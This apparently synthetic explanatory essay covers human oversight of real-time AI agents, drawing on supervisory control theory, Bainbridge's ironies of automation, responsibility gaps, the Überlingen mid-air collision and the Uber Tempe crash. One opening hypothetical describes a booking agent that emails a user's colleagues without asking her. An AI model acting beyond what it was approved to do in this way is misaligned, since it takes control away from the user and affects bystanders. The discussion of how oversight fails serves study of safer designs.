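# Human oversight of AI agents that act and respond in real time

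## What human oversight assumes, and what real-time agents change

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch an AI system, notice when it goes wrong and step in to limit the damage. Some laws require it, including the EU AI Act for high-risk systems. Much of the thinking behind it predates modern AI and comes from chemical plants, power stations and cockpits, where an operator sat at a panel and watched a mostly automatic process. That arrangement is poorly suited to an AI system that acts within seconds and asks its overseer questions along the way.

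Suppose a woman on her way to a meeting asks an AI agent on her phone to move her to an earlier train. The agent finds one, but the only seats left cost $14 more, so it asks her whether to go ahead. She taps yes. A few seconds later the agent has bought the new ticket, given up the old one and emailed everyone at the meeting that she will be early. Her tap approved the fare, but it also set off the email, which the agent hadn't asked her about.

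An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or driving, rather than only answering questions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a language model plus a control loop, an interface, a record of the current state and a set of permissions. The same model can be harmless in one setting and able to spend money in another.

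An overseer is the person, team or system whose task is to watch an agent and step in when needed. The overseer need not be the user. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, give the example of a mental-health chatbot that a patient uses while other people watch the conversation for signs of danger. In the train errand, the woman is both the user and the overseer, and she also set the goal. Her colleagues, who got the email, are neither. Zhu and Cai separate affected people like these colleagues from everyone who runs the system or gives it authority, because those affected need their own ways to complain and get a remedy.

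A person is *in the loop* if the agent must wait for their approval before it acts, and *on the loop* if the agent acts by itself while they watch and may intervene. Bonnie Docherty used the same distinction for autonomous weapons in a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, with a third category, *out of the loop*, for weapons that involve no human action. These labels fit single actions better than whole systems, because the same person can have different roles in different actions. The woman was in the loop for the fare but, at best, on the loop for the email that followed it.

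Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome, put it right and bear the consequences. Liability is accountability that a court or regulator can enforce. The agent's maker might owe the woman an explanation for the email but no money. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relation between an actor, who has to explain and justify what happened, and a forum, which can question the actor, pass judgment and perhaps impose a penalty. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) points out that the actor may be someone who did not directly cause the harm, such as a corporate officer or whoever has the money to pay.

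### Supervisory control

The standard account of how a person oversees an automatic system is called supervisory control and comes from Thomas Sheridan, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT. A computer runs its own control loop, repeatedly reading its sensors and adjusting the machinery without waiting for a person. The human supervisor gives it occasional instructions and receives a steady flow of information back. The supervisor's six tasks are planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience.

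The arrangement suited remote robots because it worked around the signal delay. An operator who steers a remote machine directly is always correcting for something that has already happened, and the late corrections can make matters worse. If the machine makes the fast corrections itself, the delay only limits how quickly the operator can assign tasks. So the machine, rather than the supervisor, was always supposed to catch errors that unfold in a second or two.

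Rules for overseeing AI tend to borrow the picture of the supervisor, and several assumptions come with it. (Sheridan did not make all of them; his definition allows for more than one operator.)

- There is one overseer, and everybody knows who it is.
- The overseer watches one system.
- There is enough time to step in.
- The overseer has an independent view of the system, one that does not rest on the system's own account of itself.
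- The overseer's input corrects the system from outside. A plant operator turns a dial and the plant responds, but the plant did not suggest turning it.

The train errand casts doubt on nearly all of these assumptions. The woman could have had several agents running at once. She knew about the fare only because the agent put it on her screen, and the agent had framed the choice. She may not have been the only overseer, since the company that runs the agent may have been watching too.

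Ditz and colleagues adopt four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and others. Overseers must know enough about the system and the effects of their interventions. They need the power to change the system's behavior. They need control over their own conduct, which fatigue or a threat can take away. They also need fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job. The list doesn't include time, though Ditz and colleagues mention time pressure as part of the working environment. For an agent that acts in seconds, having enough time to intervene is part of the power to change its behavior. A working stop button gives an overseer no power over an email that the agent has already sent. Zhu and Cai similarly warn against treating the existence of a takeover button as proof of control.

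### The timing condition

Intervention works only if

*time to notice + time to judge + time to act < time to harm*

with every time counted from the moment the agent starts on the harmful course.

The times used here for the errand are invented. The email leaves 2 seconds after the woman taps yes. She needs 1.5 seconds to see on the screen that the agent is writing to her colleagues, 3 seconds to remember that one of them should not know her plans, and 1 second to press stop. That adds up to 5.5 seconds, so she is 3.5 seconds too late. She would still be too late if she did everything twice as fast. If the agent held each outgoing email for a further 10 seconds, this one would leave 12 seconds after her tap, and she would have 6.5 seconds to spare at her ordinary speed. But the delay would not help if she had put the phone back in her pocket after tapping yes, because she would never notice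 the email.

Even a slow agent can fail the condition. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) gives the example of a technician on Earth who drives a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals that take 20 minutes each way. An image of a hole in the ground is 20 minutes old when it arrives, and the command to stop takes another 20 minutes to reach the vehicle. If the technician takes one minute to decide, the total delay is 41 minutes. A vehicle moving at one centimeter per second covers almost 25 meters in that time, and only 60 centimeters of that is due to the technician's decision time.

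In both cases, making the human faster or more careful helps very little. Delaying the harm helps more, as does letting something closer to the action stop it.

An approval prompt is an agent's request for permission to take one particular action. The agent waits for an answer, so the harm cannbegin until the person decides, and they can take as long as they like. The agent then moves at a human pace, and safety depends on whether the person understood the request. A person on the loop does not get this pause, because the agent keeps acting while they supervise it.

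### Why watching is hard

The time to judge is probably the easiest of the three human times to underestimate. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching an automatic system doesn't have that feel when the alarm goes off, and must either act on very little information or spend time finding out what is happening.

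Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process industries, with some examples from aircraft. The ironies of the title begin with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to replace the operator with automation. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of the hardest tasks, the ones nobody could work out how to automate, and the skills needed for them fade from lack of use. When the automation hands over control, something is usually wrong with the plant, so the operator needs to be more skilled than average at a time when those skills have faded.

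Bainbridge cites vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when monitoring a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too big to control.

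A company installs a computer because it takes more factors into account than a person and makes certain decisions faster and better. The company then asks a person to make sure those decisions are right, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The person cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge at some higher level whether the results look acceptable. It is unclear why human judgment should be relied on for this if the company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough.

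Later researchers called part of this the *out-of-the-loop performance problem*. People who monitor automation lose manual skill and awareness of the current situation, so they perform badly when they have to take over. (The name is unrelated to Docherty's category of weapons, and the person here is usually on the loop.) One cause is automation complacency, the decline in people's attention when the system they are watching is nearly always right. Researchers have attributed several accidents to the problem, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 and the Knight Capital trading failure of 2012.

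The half-hour limit does not carry over neatly to AI agents, because it applies to screens on which almost nothing happens. An agent that produces pages of text and dozens of small actions gives a person too much to read, which is roughly the opposite problem, and the vigilance studies do not establish how long a person can sustain that reading. The argument about checking a faster decision-maker carries over very well, since it depends only on the difference in speed and the reason for buying the machine.

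Bainbridge did offer remedies, including regular practice at manual control, simulator training and better alarms. However, she saw no role for the human in failures that happen within a few seconds and without warning. She argued that these require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

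### Three ways the roles blur

Supervisory control gives the human and the machine separate roles. Agents that act in real time can blur this separation in three ways, all of which may occur in a single task.

Machines were checking people's actions before AI agents existed. Bainbridge discusses devices that counteract human error, from simple interlocks, which physically block a wrong action, to complex computation while the plant is running. The booking agent would do the same if it compared the woman's request with her calendar and warned her that she had the wrong day. She would then have to decide whether to believe the warning. Bainbridge observes that people respond more slowly when they follow advice than when they work out the steps themselves, so a warning can use up some of the time it was meant to save.

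**The person's input becomes part of what the agent acts on.** Zhu and Cai describe an agent's basic cycle: choose a step, take it, observe the result, and base the next step on that observation. A human's answer enters the cycle much as a search result does. When the woman said yes, she was making a decision about $14, but her answer was also the input that led to the email. If the agent had misread the fare, it would have carried the mistake into its next step with her approval. A record of approvals therefore shows that a person agreed, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone checked the information behind the request.

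Matthias noticed a slower form of this in elevators that learn from their passengers. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, such a system may learn to leave idle cars there, and then it has to unlearn this. Passengers shape its behavior without meaning to, and its designer can neither predict nor control their influence. Agents built on language models can adapt without retraining because they can keep written feedback on earlier failures and use it in later attempts, as Zhu and Cai report.

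If people are too slow to monitor an agent, the obvious remedy is a faster automatic monitor. Bainbridge considered this remedy in the form of alarms, and asked who would notice when the alarm system was broken. She suggested "alarms on alarms", if necessary, where rare events need quick attention, but the same question then applies to the added alarms.

In Ditz and colleagues' model of oversight, the human overseer receives operating data from the AI system and passes them to a separate computer system, which advises on what to do. The overseer depends on both systems, so an attacker who tampers with either can mislead them. Users can also bypass both systems by reporting trouble directly to the people in charge of oversight. The second system is useful only to the extent that it differs from the first, because similar systems may fail together. Zhu and Cai list such correlated failure among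 the drawbacks of systems that combine several agents.

### The responsibility gap and the problem of many hands

It seems unfair to blame the person watching for harm they could not have stopped, but it may not be clear whom else to blame. Two ideas in the philosophy of technology deal with this problem, and people often confuse them.

The first is Matthias's responsibility gap, which starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The operating manual for an ordinary machine tells the user what it will do, and by using it as intended the user accepts responsibility for the result. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is therefore at fault, though the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes. This division is hard to apply to a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. Suppose one of the learning elevators strands an executive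 for half an hour and a business deal suffers. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale in ways nobody could have predicted, and the building's owner did not tell it to strand anyone. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

Matthias also considers the reply that a human expert should check the machine's decisions. One of the paper's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. The same goes for many agents, whose appeal is that they do the work while their owner does something else.

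The main objection is that Matthias looks for control at the wrong moment. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that there are no responsibility gaps. On their view, some harms are accidents for which blame was never appropriate. For others, somebody is indirectly to blame, like a person who does damage while drunk but could have prevented it while sober. Whoever allowed the booking agent to send emails with no delay had a similar chance to prevent harm. They see the real problem as a "control gap", in which an artificial agent exercises less control than it morally ought to have or imitate. Such gaps expose other people to unacceptable risk, so there is a duty to close them, for instance through human control or safety engineering.

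The objection seems mostly right for failures of oversight, since people chose the agent's permissions, what the overseer would see and how quickly a stop command would work. It is less convincing when no reasonable designer would have foreseen the agent's behavior. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call that an accident. Matthias similarly holds that when a technician's remotely driven vehicle falls into a hole, no one is responsible and society bears the loss. They disagree about whether blame is ever fitting when no human deserves it.

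In practice, people may still blame someone for a system that person had little control over. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*.

The other idea is the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a system, the person closest to an accident is often not the one who made the decision that led to it. Dennis Thompson wrote about the problem in 1980 in connection with public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in a 1996 paper, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, set out the four levels at which she saw it happen. First, companies make software, and no single person in a company is responsible for every decision. Second, separate groups of engineers write separate parts, and some parts come from outside. Third, the finished program depends on other programs. Fourth, it runs on hardware,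 so it can be hard to tell whether the code, the machine or the connection between them was at fault. AI involves even more people, because developers often build on general-purpose models trained by another company.

Cooper and colleagues nonetheless argue that tracing a harm back through the layers is a technical challenge that people can address. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 chapter from Cambridge University Press, makes the related point that people can still be responsible for a harm when many contributed to it. Its example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty lay in working out how much each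 of them was. Better records would help a great deal in such cases, so it matters what an agent's operator logs and who gets to see it. They would not help if Matthias is right, because there would be no responsible person to find.

### Three questions for any case

The answer to who watched whom should include the machines that watched people or other machines, and anyone whose answers the agent was acting on.

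Whether the watcher could have changed the outcome depends first on whether they had time to act. It then depends on whether they could see events independently of the agent, understood what was happening, and had a control that worked.

*Who answered for the damage?* Different people may have explained what happened, repaired the damage, paid for it or lost a job over it. The person who lost a job may also have had the least power to prevent the damage.

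## When a collision-warning system and a controller give opposite orders

Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane collided above Überlingen, a town on Lake Constance in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. The passenger jet, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154, was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. The cargo plane, a DHL Boeing 757, was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both aircraft had a working collision-warning system, and an air traffic controller in Zurich had seen the danger and acted on it. But one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed the warning system, so both aircraft descended.

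### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

The warning system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It applies fixed rules to a few measurements, so it is automated but not AI. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and uses the replies to work out each one's distance, direction and altitude. Every second it recalculates the time left until the closest approach. At cruising height, it issues a *traffic advisory* when about 48 seconds remain. A voice calls "traffic, traffic", and the crew should look for the other aircraft but not yet maneuver. At about 35 seconds, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend at a set rate, which the pilot should begin to follow within five seconds.

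The TCAS computers on the two aircraft coordinate their resolution advisories so that one crew climbs and the other descends. TCAS doesn't fly the aircraft, so the plan depends on both crews carrying it out.

Over Überlingen both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet. They reported their altitudes in steps of 25 feet, and the Boeing was one or two steps lower. TCAS avoids flight paths that cross, so it assigned the descent to the Boeing and the climb to the Tupolev. If the Tupolev had been lower by the same margin, TCAS would presumably have ordered it to descend, as the controller did.

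TCAS received no information about the controller's instructions. The equipment included an automatic link for reporting resolution advisories to the ground, but nobody had activated it yet, so a controller learned of an advisory only if a pilot reported it by radio.

### The last 50 seconds

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the final minute from flight recorders, radar data and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer. In the Tupolev, a captain was flying under the supervision of an instructor, who was in command. A copilot with no assigned duties on this flight sat behind them.

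| Seconds before collision | Controller in Zurich | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | Instructor orders a descent before the controller has finished speaking | |
| 36 | Finishes the instruction | Captain starts down as TCAS calls "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the captain complies within about two seconds |
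| 33 | | Copilot points out that TCAS is calling for a climb; instructor replies, "He is guiding us down" | |
| 29 | Repeats the instruction | Instructor acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| About 20 | Says the other aircraft is to the right, when it is to the left | Instructor searches the wrong part of the sky | |
| 13 | Does not hear the Boeing's report | | Crew reports "TCAS descent" |
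| 8 | Radar screen shows the Boeing's descent clearly for the first time | TCAS: "increase climb"; copilot speaks up again | |
| 1–2 | | Captain pulls up hard | Captain pushes the nose fully down |

The controller did what overseers are supposed to do when he saw a conflict and intervened while there was still time to prevent a collision. He began speaking seven seconds before TCAS issued its resolution advisory, so he wasn't overruling it. But his instruction canceled one of the two coordinated maneuvers in TCAS's plan, which he could not see.

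The controller repeated his instruction to descend because the Tupolev crew had not replied. The BFU attributes their silence to their disagreement over the TCAS advisory. The second instruction made matters worse because it ended that discussion and seemed to confirm that descending was right.

The BFU could not establish why the instructor followed the controller. He may have trusted controllers more than TCAS, or doubted that an advisory allowed him to depart from a controller's instruction. He also may not have known that TCAS would normally direct the other aircraft the opposite way. The investigators assume that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

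The controller had little chance of discovering the mistake. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and by the time it clearly showed the Boeing descending, only eight seconds remained for him to judge the situation and speak and for a crew to respond. He was no longer watching by then, because he had seen the Tupolev start to descend, considered the problem solved and turned to another aircraft at the next workstation. The Boeing crew's report came 23 seconds after the advisory, partly because the controller and the Tupolev crew had been using the frequency, and it overlapped with a call from the aircraft he had turned to.

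The version of TCAS on both aircraft, version 7, could reverse an advisory, for example by switching a crew from a descent to a climb. To prevent frequent reversals, its designers had set several conditions, one of which was that the aircraft due to climb must already be more than 100 feet above the other. The Boeing and the Tupolev were less than 100 feet apart in altitude as they descended, so TCAS did not issue a reversal. Instead, it issued an advisory for the Boeing crew to descend faster. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident, and a simulation by the European agency Eurocontrol indicated that it would have produced a reversal in time, provided that the Boeing crew followed it.

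### One controller and no telephone

To keep the aircraft the required distance apart, the controller needed to order the descent at least 103 seconds before the collision. He gave the order a minute late, having been busy with a delayed Airbus approaching the nearby Friedrichshafen airport.

Two controllers were on the roster that night, but one had gone to rest in a lounge about 20 minutes before the collision, a practice management had tolerated for years. The remaining controller had to plan traffic, direct it by radio and guide the Airbus in. He had also taken over some of the supervisor's duties when the supervisor went home. He moved between two workstations that used different radio frequencies and showed the airspace at different scales.

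Technicians were reorganizing the center's airspace sectors that night, which put the radar system into a reduced mode. The controller did not realize that this mode disabled a visual alert that would have flagged the two aircraft about two and a half minutes before they collided. A separate audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. The technicians had also disconnected the main telephone system, and the backup had a fault. The controller tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen about the Airbus.

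Controllers at a neighboring center in Karlsruhe did receive an alert, just over two minutes before the collision. They phoned Zurich eleven times without getting through. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside their own area, and they could not reach him. The BFU defends their decision not to broadcast, arguing that a warning would have caused confusion and very probably would not have prevented the collision. These controllers met the knowledge condition for effective oversight but had no power to act on what they knew.

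A system manager and a technical expert were also in the control room during the work and could have helped, but nobody had told the controller what they were there to do. He did not call his colleague back from the lounge either, because he thought he could manage. That was a reasonable judgment when he made it, with only three aircraft to handle, but it left nobody to notice when he could no longer manage. The BFU lists his late instruction among the immediate causes and the staffing arrangements among the systemic ones. It found no reason to doubt his competence in general.

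### Which instruction comes first

The BFU concludes that the design of TCAS allows only one procedure, which is for the crew to follow a resolution advisory without delay and then tell the controller. The documents in force in 2002 did not make this clear. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, said in its operating procedures that TCAS was there to assist pilots, who kept their "best judgement and full authority". ICAO's warning against maneuvering opposite to an advisory appeared in an annex devoted mainly to technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could easily take to mean that the controller had priority.

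The Tupolev's manual described following controllers' instructions and keeping a visual lookout as the most important means of avoiding collisions, but it also prohibited any maneuver against a TCAS advisory. European guidance told pilots to follow TCAS if a controller gave an opposite order, but it had no legal force for either airline. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that ambiguity in ICAO's rules had led national regulators and equipment makers to interpret the procedures differently. The Boeing pilots had practiced TCAS maneuvers in a simulator, but never with a controller telling them to do the opposite, and the Tupolev crew had had no simulator training with TCAS.

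Since ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003, pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must not maneuver in the opposite direction. The next version of TCAS, 7.1, improved the reversal logic for when one crew does not comply. Its standard appeared in 2008, and European rules required it on existing airliners by December 2015.

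TCAS should have priority even though the controller's plan was also sound. The BFU found that his instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Its report also cites the Eurocontrol analysis, which found that the first TCAS advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. But a rule giving the controller priority would not have prevented the collision. The Tupolev crew would have descended, as they did, and the Boeing crew, who had no instruction from the controller, would have followed TCAS and descended as well. A controller speaks to one aircraft at a time, while TCAS gives both crews their parts of the same plan almost simultaneously. Once it has done so, only a rule that favors TCAS can keep them both on that plan.

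Under this rule, crews will also obey TCAS when it is wrong. TCAS relies on the altitudes that aircraft report, and an airliner carries no second unit to check it. If a faulty instrument reported an aircraft's altitude as several hundred feet too high, TCAS could send another aircraft toward it, and a well-trained crew would obey at once. Pilots can disregard an advisory if they have clearly identified the other aircraft and can see that no maneuver is necessary, but this exception is of little use at night. The two aircraft over Überlingen were approaching each other at about 700 knots, and neither crew could have judged the other's height by eye until the last few seconds.

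The Boeing crew did everything the present rule requires and were still killed, because the warning system's plan depended on another crew that was not following it. The rule also limits a controller who has better information. Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's flight path and may only pass on information about other traffic. The rule still seems right, because without it each crew would have to guess, in those 35 seconds, which instruction the other was following.

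Even when the rule is clear, crews may not follow it. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. According to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum, a controller's clearance had put them on converging paths. One crew first followed TCAS, then switched to the controller's instructions.

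### Who answered for the collision

By law, the BFU investigates only to prevent future accidents and does not assign blame or liability. FlightGlobal reported that Skyguide, the Swiss company that ran the Zurich center, accepted the criticism of its controller training and safety management.

The controller never stood trial. A man whose wife and two children had died on the Tupolev killed him in February 2004, three months before the investigators published their report. A Swiss court later convicted the man of the killing.

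In 2007 a court in Bülach, near Zurich, tried eight Skyguide employees for negligent homicide. It acquitted four and convicted four, giving three of them suspended prison sentences and the fourth a fine. The convictions fit Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's view that people who had an earlier chance to prevent a harm can be indirectly to blame for it. But because all the defendants worked for Skyguide, the trial held nobody accountable for the unclear international rules or the weakness in the reversal logic.

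### Controllers who work with AI advice

Some software that advises controllers does use AI, and its advice can arrive much earlier than a TCAS warning. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a general framework for human oversight and apply it to air traffic control, among other fields. The AI tools in their example forecast traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predict the paths of individual aircraft, warn of possible collisions and recommend ways to avoid them. A recommendation can solve one conflict while creating another, or fail to account for something the controller knows.

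When the system advises the controller, the controller can usually weigh its advice before any pilot has to act, so there is less need for a fixed rule about which has priority. The controller can accept, modify or override a recommendation, check with a pilot or supervisor, or temporarily disable the function.

Gaube and colleagues require human oversight to be deliberate, and they divide it into at least three layers. Real-time oversight means correcting individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight means looking for patterns and changing the system or the way people work with it, and compliance oversight means enforcing regulations and contracts. At Zurich, the controller provided real-time oversight, and the custom of leaving one person in charge at night was a failure of systemic oversight.

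In the framework's air traffic example, real-time oversight is part of the controller's ordinary work, and every decision to accept or override a recommendation is an act of oversight. This is realistic, because a busy controller has no separate moment for checking the software, but it is hard to reconcile with the requirement that oversight be deliberate. A controller who accepts 40 recommendations in an hour without thinking about them would have performed 40 acts of oversight. The framework's own test is more demanding. Oversight must make harm less likely and less severe, which cannot be established from a log of accepted recommendations. The example is also an illustration written by specialists, not a study of controllers at work, so it provides no evidence of how often controllers override the software or whether they are right to do so.

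These decisions can also affect later versions of the software. In the example, developers analyze which recommendations controllers accepted or rejected and use the logged data to find faults and retrain the models. A careless acceptance could therefore count as evidence that the recommendation was good.

Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight may fail because the duties of controllers and their supervisors are unclear. Controllers watch their own sectors, while supervisors watch several sectors, the software's performance and each controller's workload. Both have the authority to override recommendations and to disable a malfunctioning system. Suppose the software starts recommending poor routes in one sector. The controller overrides each one and assumes the supervisor has noticed the pattern. The supervisor sees traffic moving safely and assumes the controller would report a problem.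 As a result, the software stays on even though either of them could switch it off.

The framework includes a template for organizations to record who may halt a system, when they should intervene and whom they should tell. When the researchers filled it in for an AI system that assesses job applicants, they found the same weakness: responsibility could become diffused between two official overseers.

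## Driver-assistance cars and test vehicles, where person and car monitor each other

It is usually clear who oversees a car, because only one person sits behind the wheel, but it is less clear whether that person is watching. Some cars now check with a camera pointed at the driver, so the driver and the car monitor each other.

A driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and keeps a distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and remains responsible for avoiding hazards. An automated driving system does all the driving on routes its developer has chosen. During testing, an employee of the developer usually sits in the driver's seat, ready to take over. In both kinds of vehicle, the person is on the loop and has very little to do on most trips.

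### What the software detected in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an automated test vehicle. Uber had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, with sensors and its own driving software. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such crashes to prevent others and does not assign blame. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the impact from the vehicle's data and video.

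| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down toward the bottom of the center console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Switches to "other" (an unknown object) and predicts that it will stay still | |
| 4.2 | Switches back to vehicle | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Switches to bicycle, then predicts that it will travel along the next lane | |
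| 1.5 | Switches to unknown object, partly in the SUV's lane; plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Switches to bicycle, now in the SUV's path; holds back braking for one second | |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not predict her path. It based its predictions partly on an object's past positions, which it discarded every time it reclassified the object. As Herzberg walked steadily toward the SUV's lane, the software treated her as a series of new objects and predicted that most of them would stand still or keep to their own lane. Uber had also not designed the software to consider that a pedestrian might intend to cross outside a crosswalk, even though its operators routinely encountered such pedestrians and their training included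 motorized dummies simulating them.

The one-second delay before braking, which Uber called action suppression, was a precaution against false alarms. The system defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During the delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real and the operator had a chance to take over, although the system did not alert the operator that the delay had begun. After the delay, the software braked hard only if it could avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, without braking hard to reduce the impact.

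Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. Braking that builds up at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the software recognized the emergency with only 1.2 seconds left. There was more time to act in the preceding 4.4 seconds, when the software had detected something and kept changing its classification.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank commands from two systems. In Volvo's later simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations on Herzberg's path and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British organization, staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard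 Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber and Volvo could have solved the technical problems earlier. When Uber resumed road testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequencies and agreed with Volvo on which system should have priority.

### What Uber left to the operator

With the Volvo system off and Uber's own braking restricted, the remaining safeguard was Vasquez's attention. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash, but Vasquez had about one second. Footage from a camera facing her shows that she was looking down toward the bottom of the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down there 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. On the previous lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds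 without a break on the same stretch of road.

Streaming records show that Vasquez's account was playing a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet through which operators dealt with the driving system, but the tablet's data contradict this. Her lawyers later said, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She pleaded guilty, so no trial settled what she was looking at.

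Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's procedures required two people in each test vehicle. One watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat and noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then installed the tablet, which made note-taking simpler, and gave both tasks to the driver. This allowed it to run more vehicles, but the driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and nobody else was in the car to notice a hazard. A colleague in the passenger seat might have seen Herzberg, and would very probably have objected to the driver watching the television show.

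Uber could have learned about the phone use from its own recordings. Supervisors said they rarely reviewed the videos, and the company told investigators that checks usually followed a report of an infraction. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Because it checked so rarely, it should have expected that there were more. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

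The NTSB calls Vasquez's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which can get worse as the software improves. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, applied the term to Uber's managers too. He wrote that the company decided it did not need a dedicated observer because the cars had been performing so well.

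Arizona also treated the operator as a safeguard. Under an order from the governor that took effect that month, a company that tested cars with nobody inside had to certify to the state in writing that it met certain safety conditions. Companies with a person in the car did not have to, so Uber submitted nothing. The state required less of Uber because Vasquez was there, but did not check whether Uber had made it likely that she would pay attention.

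### The decision not to charge Uber

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, the Yavapai county attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She cited a thorough review of the evidence but gave no other reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing program.

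Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offense was an undesignated felony, which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanor if she completed probation. Uber had combined two jobs into one about five months before the crash, so the prosecutor was not quite right to tell the judge that the defendant "had one job and one job only," as NHPR reported.

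### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses the Tempe crash at a time when Vasquez was facing possible charges. A car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame despite having had only limited control, which protects the technical system's reputation instead of the person.

One of Elish's main examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press at first blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. The plant's managers had also tolerated filters that kept clogging.

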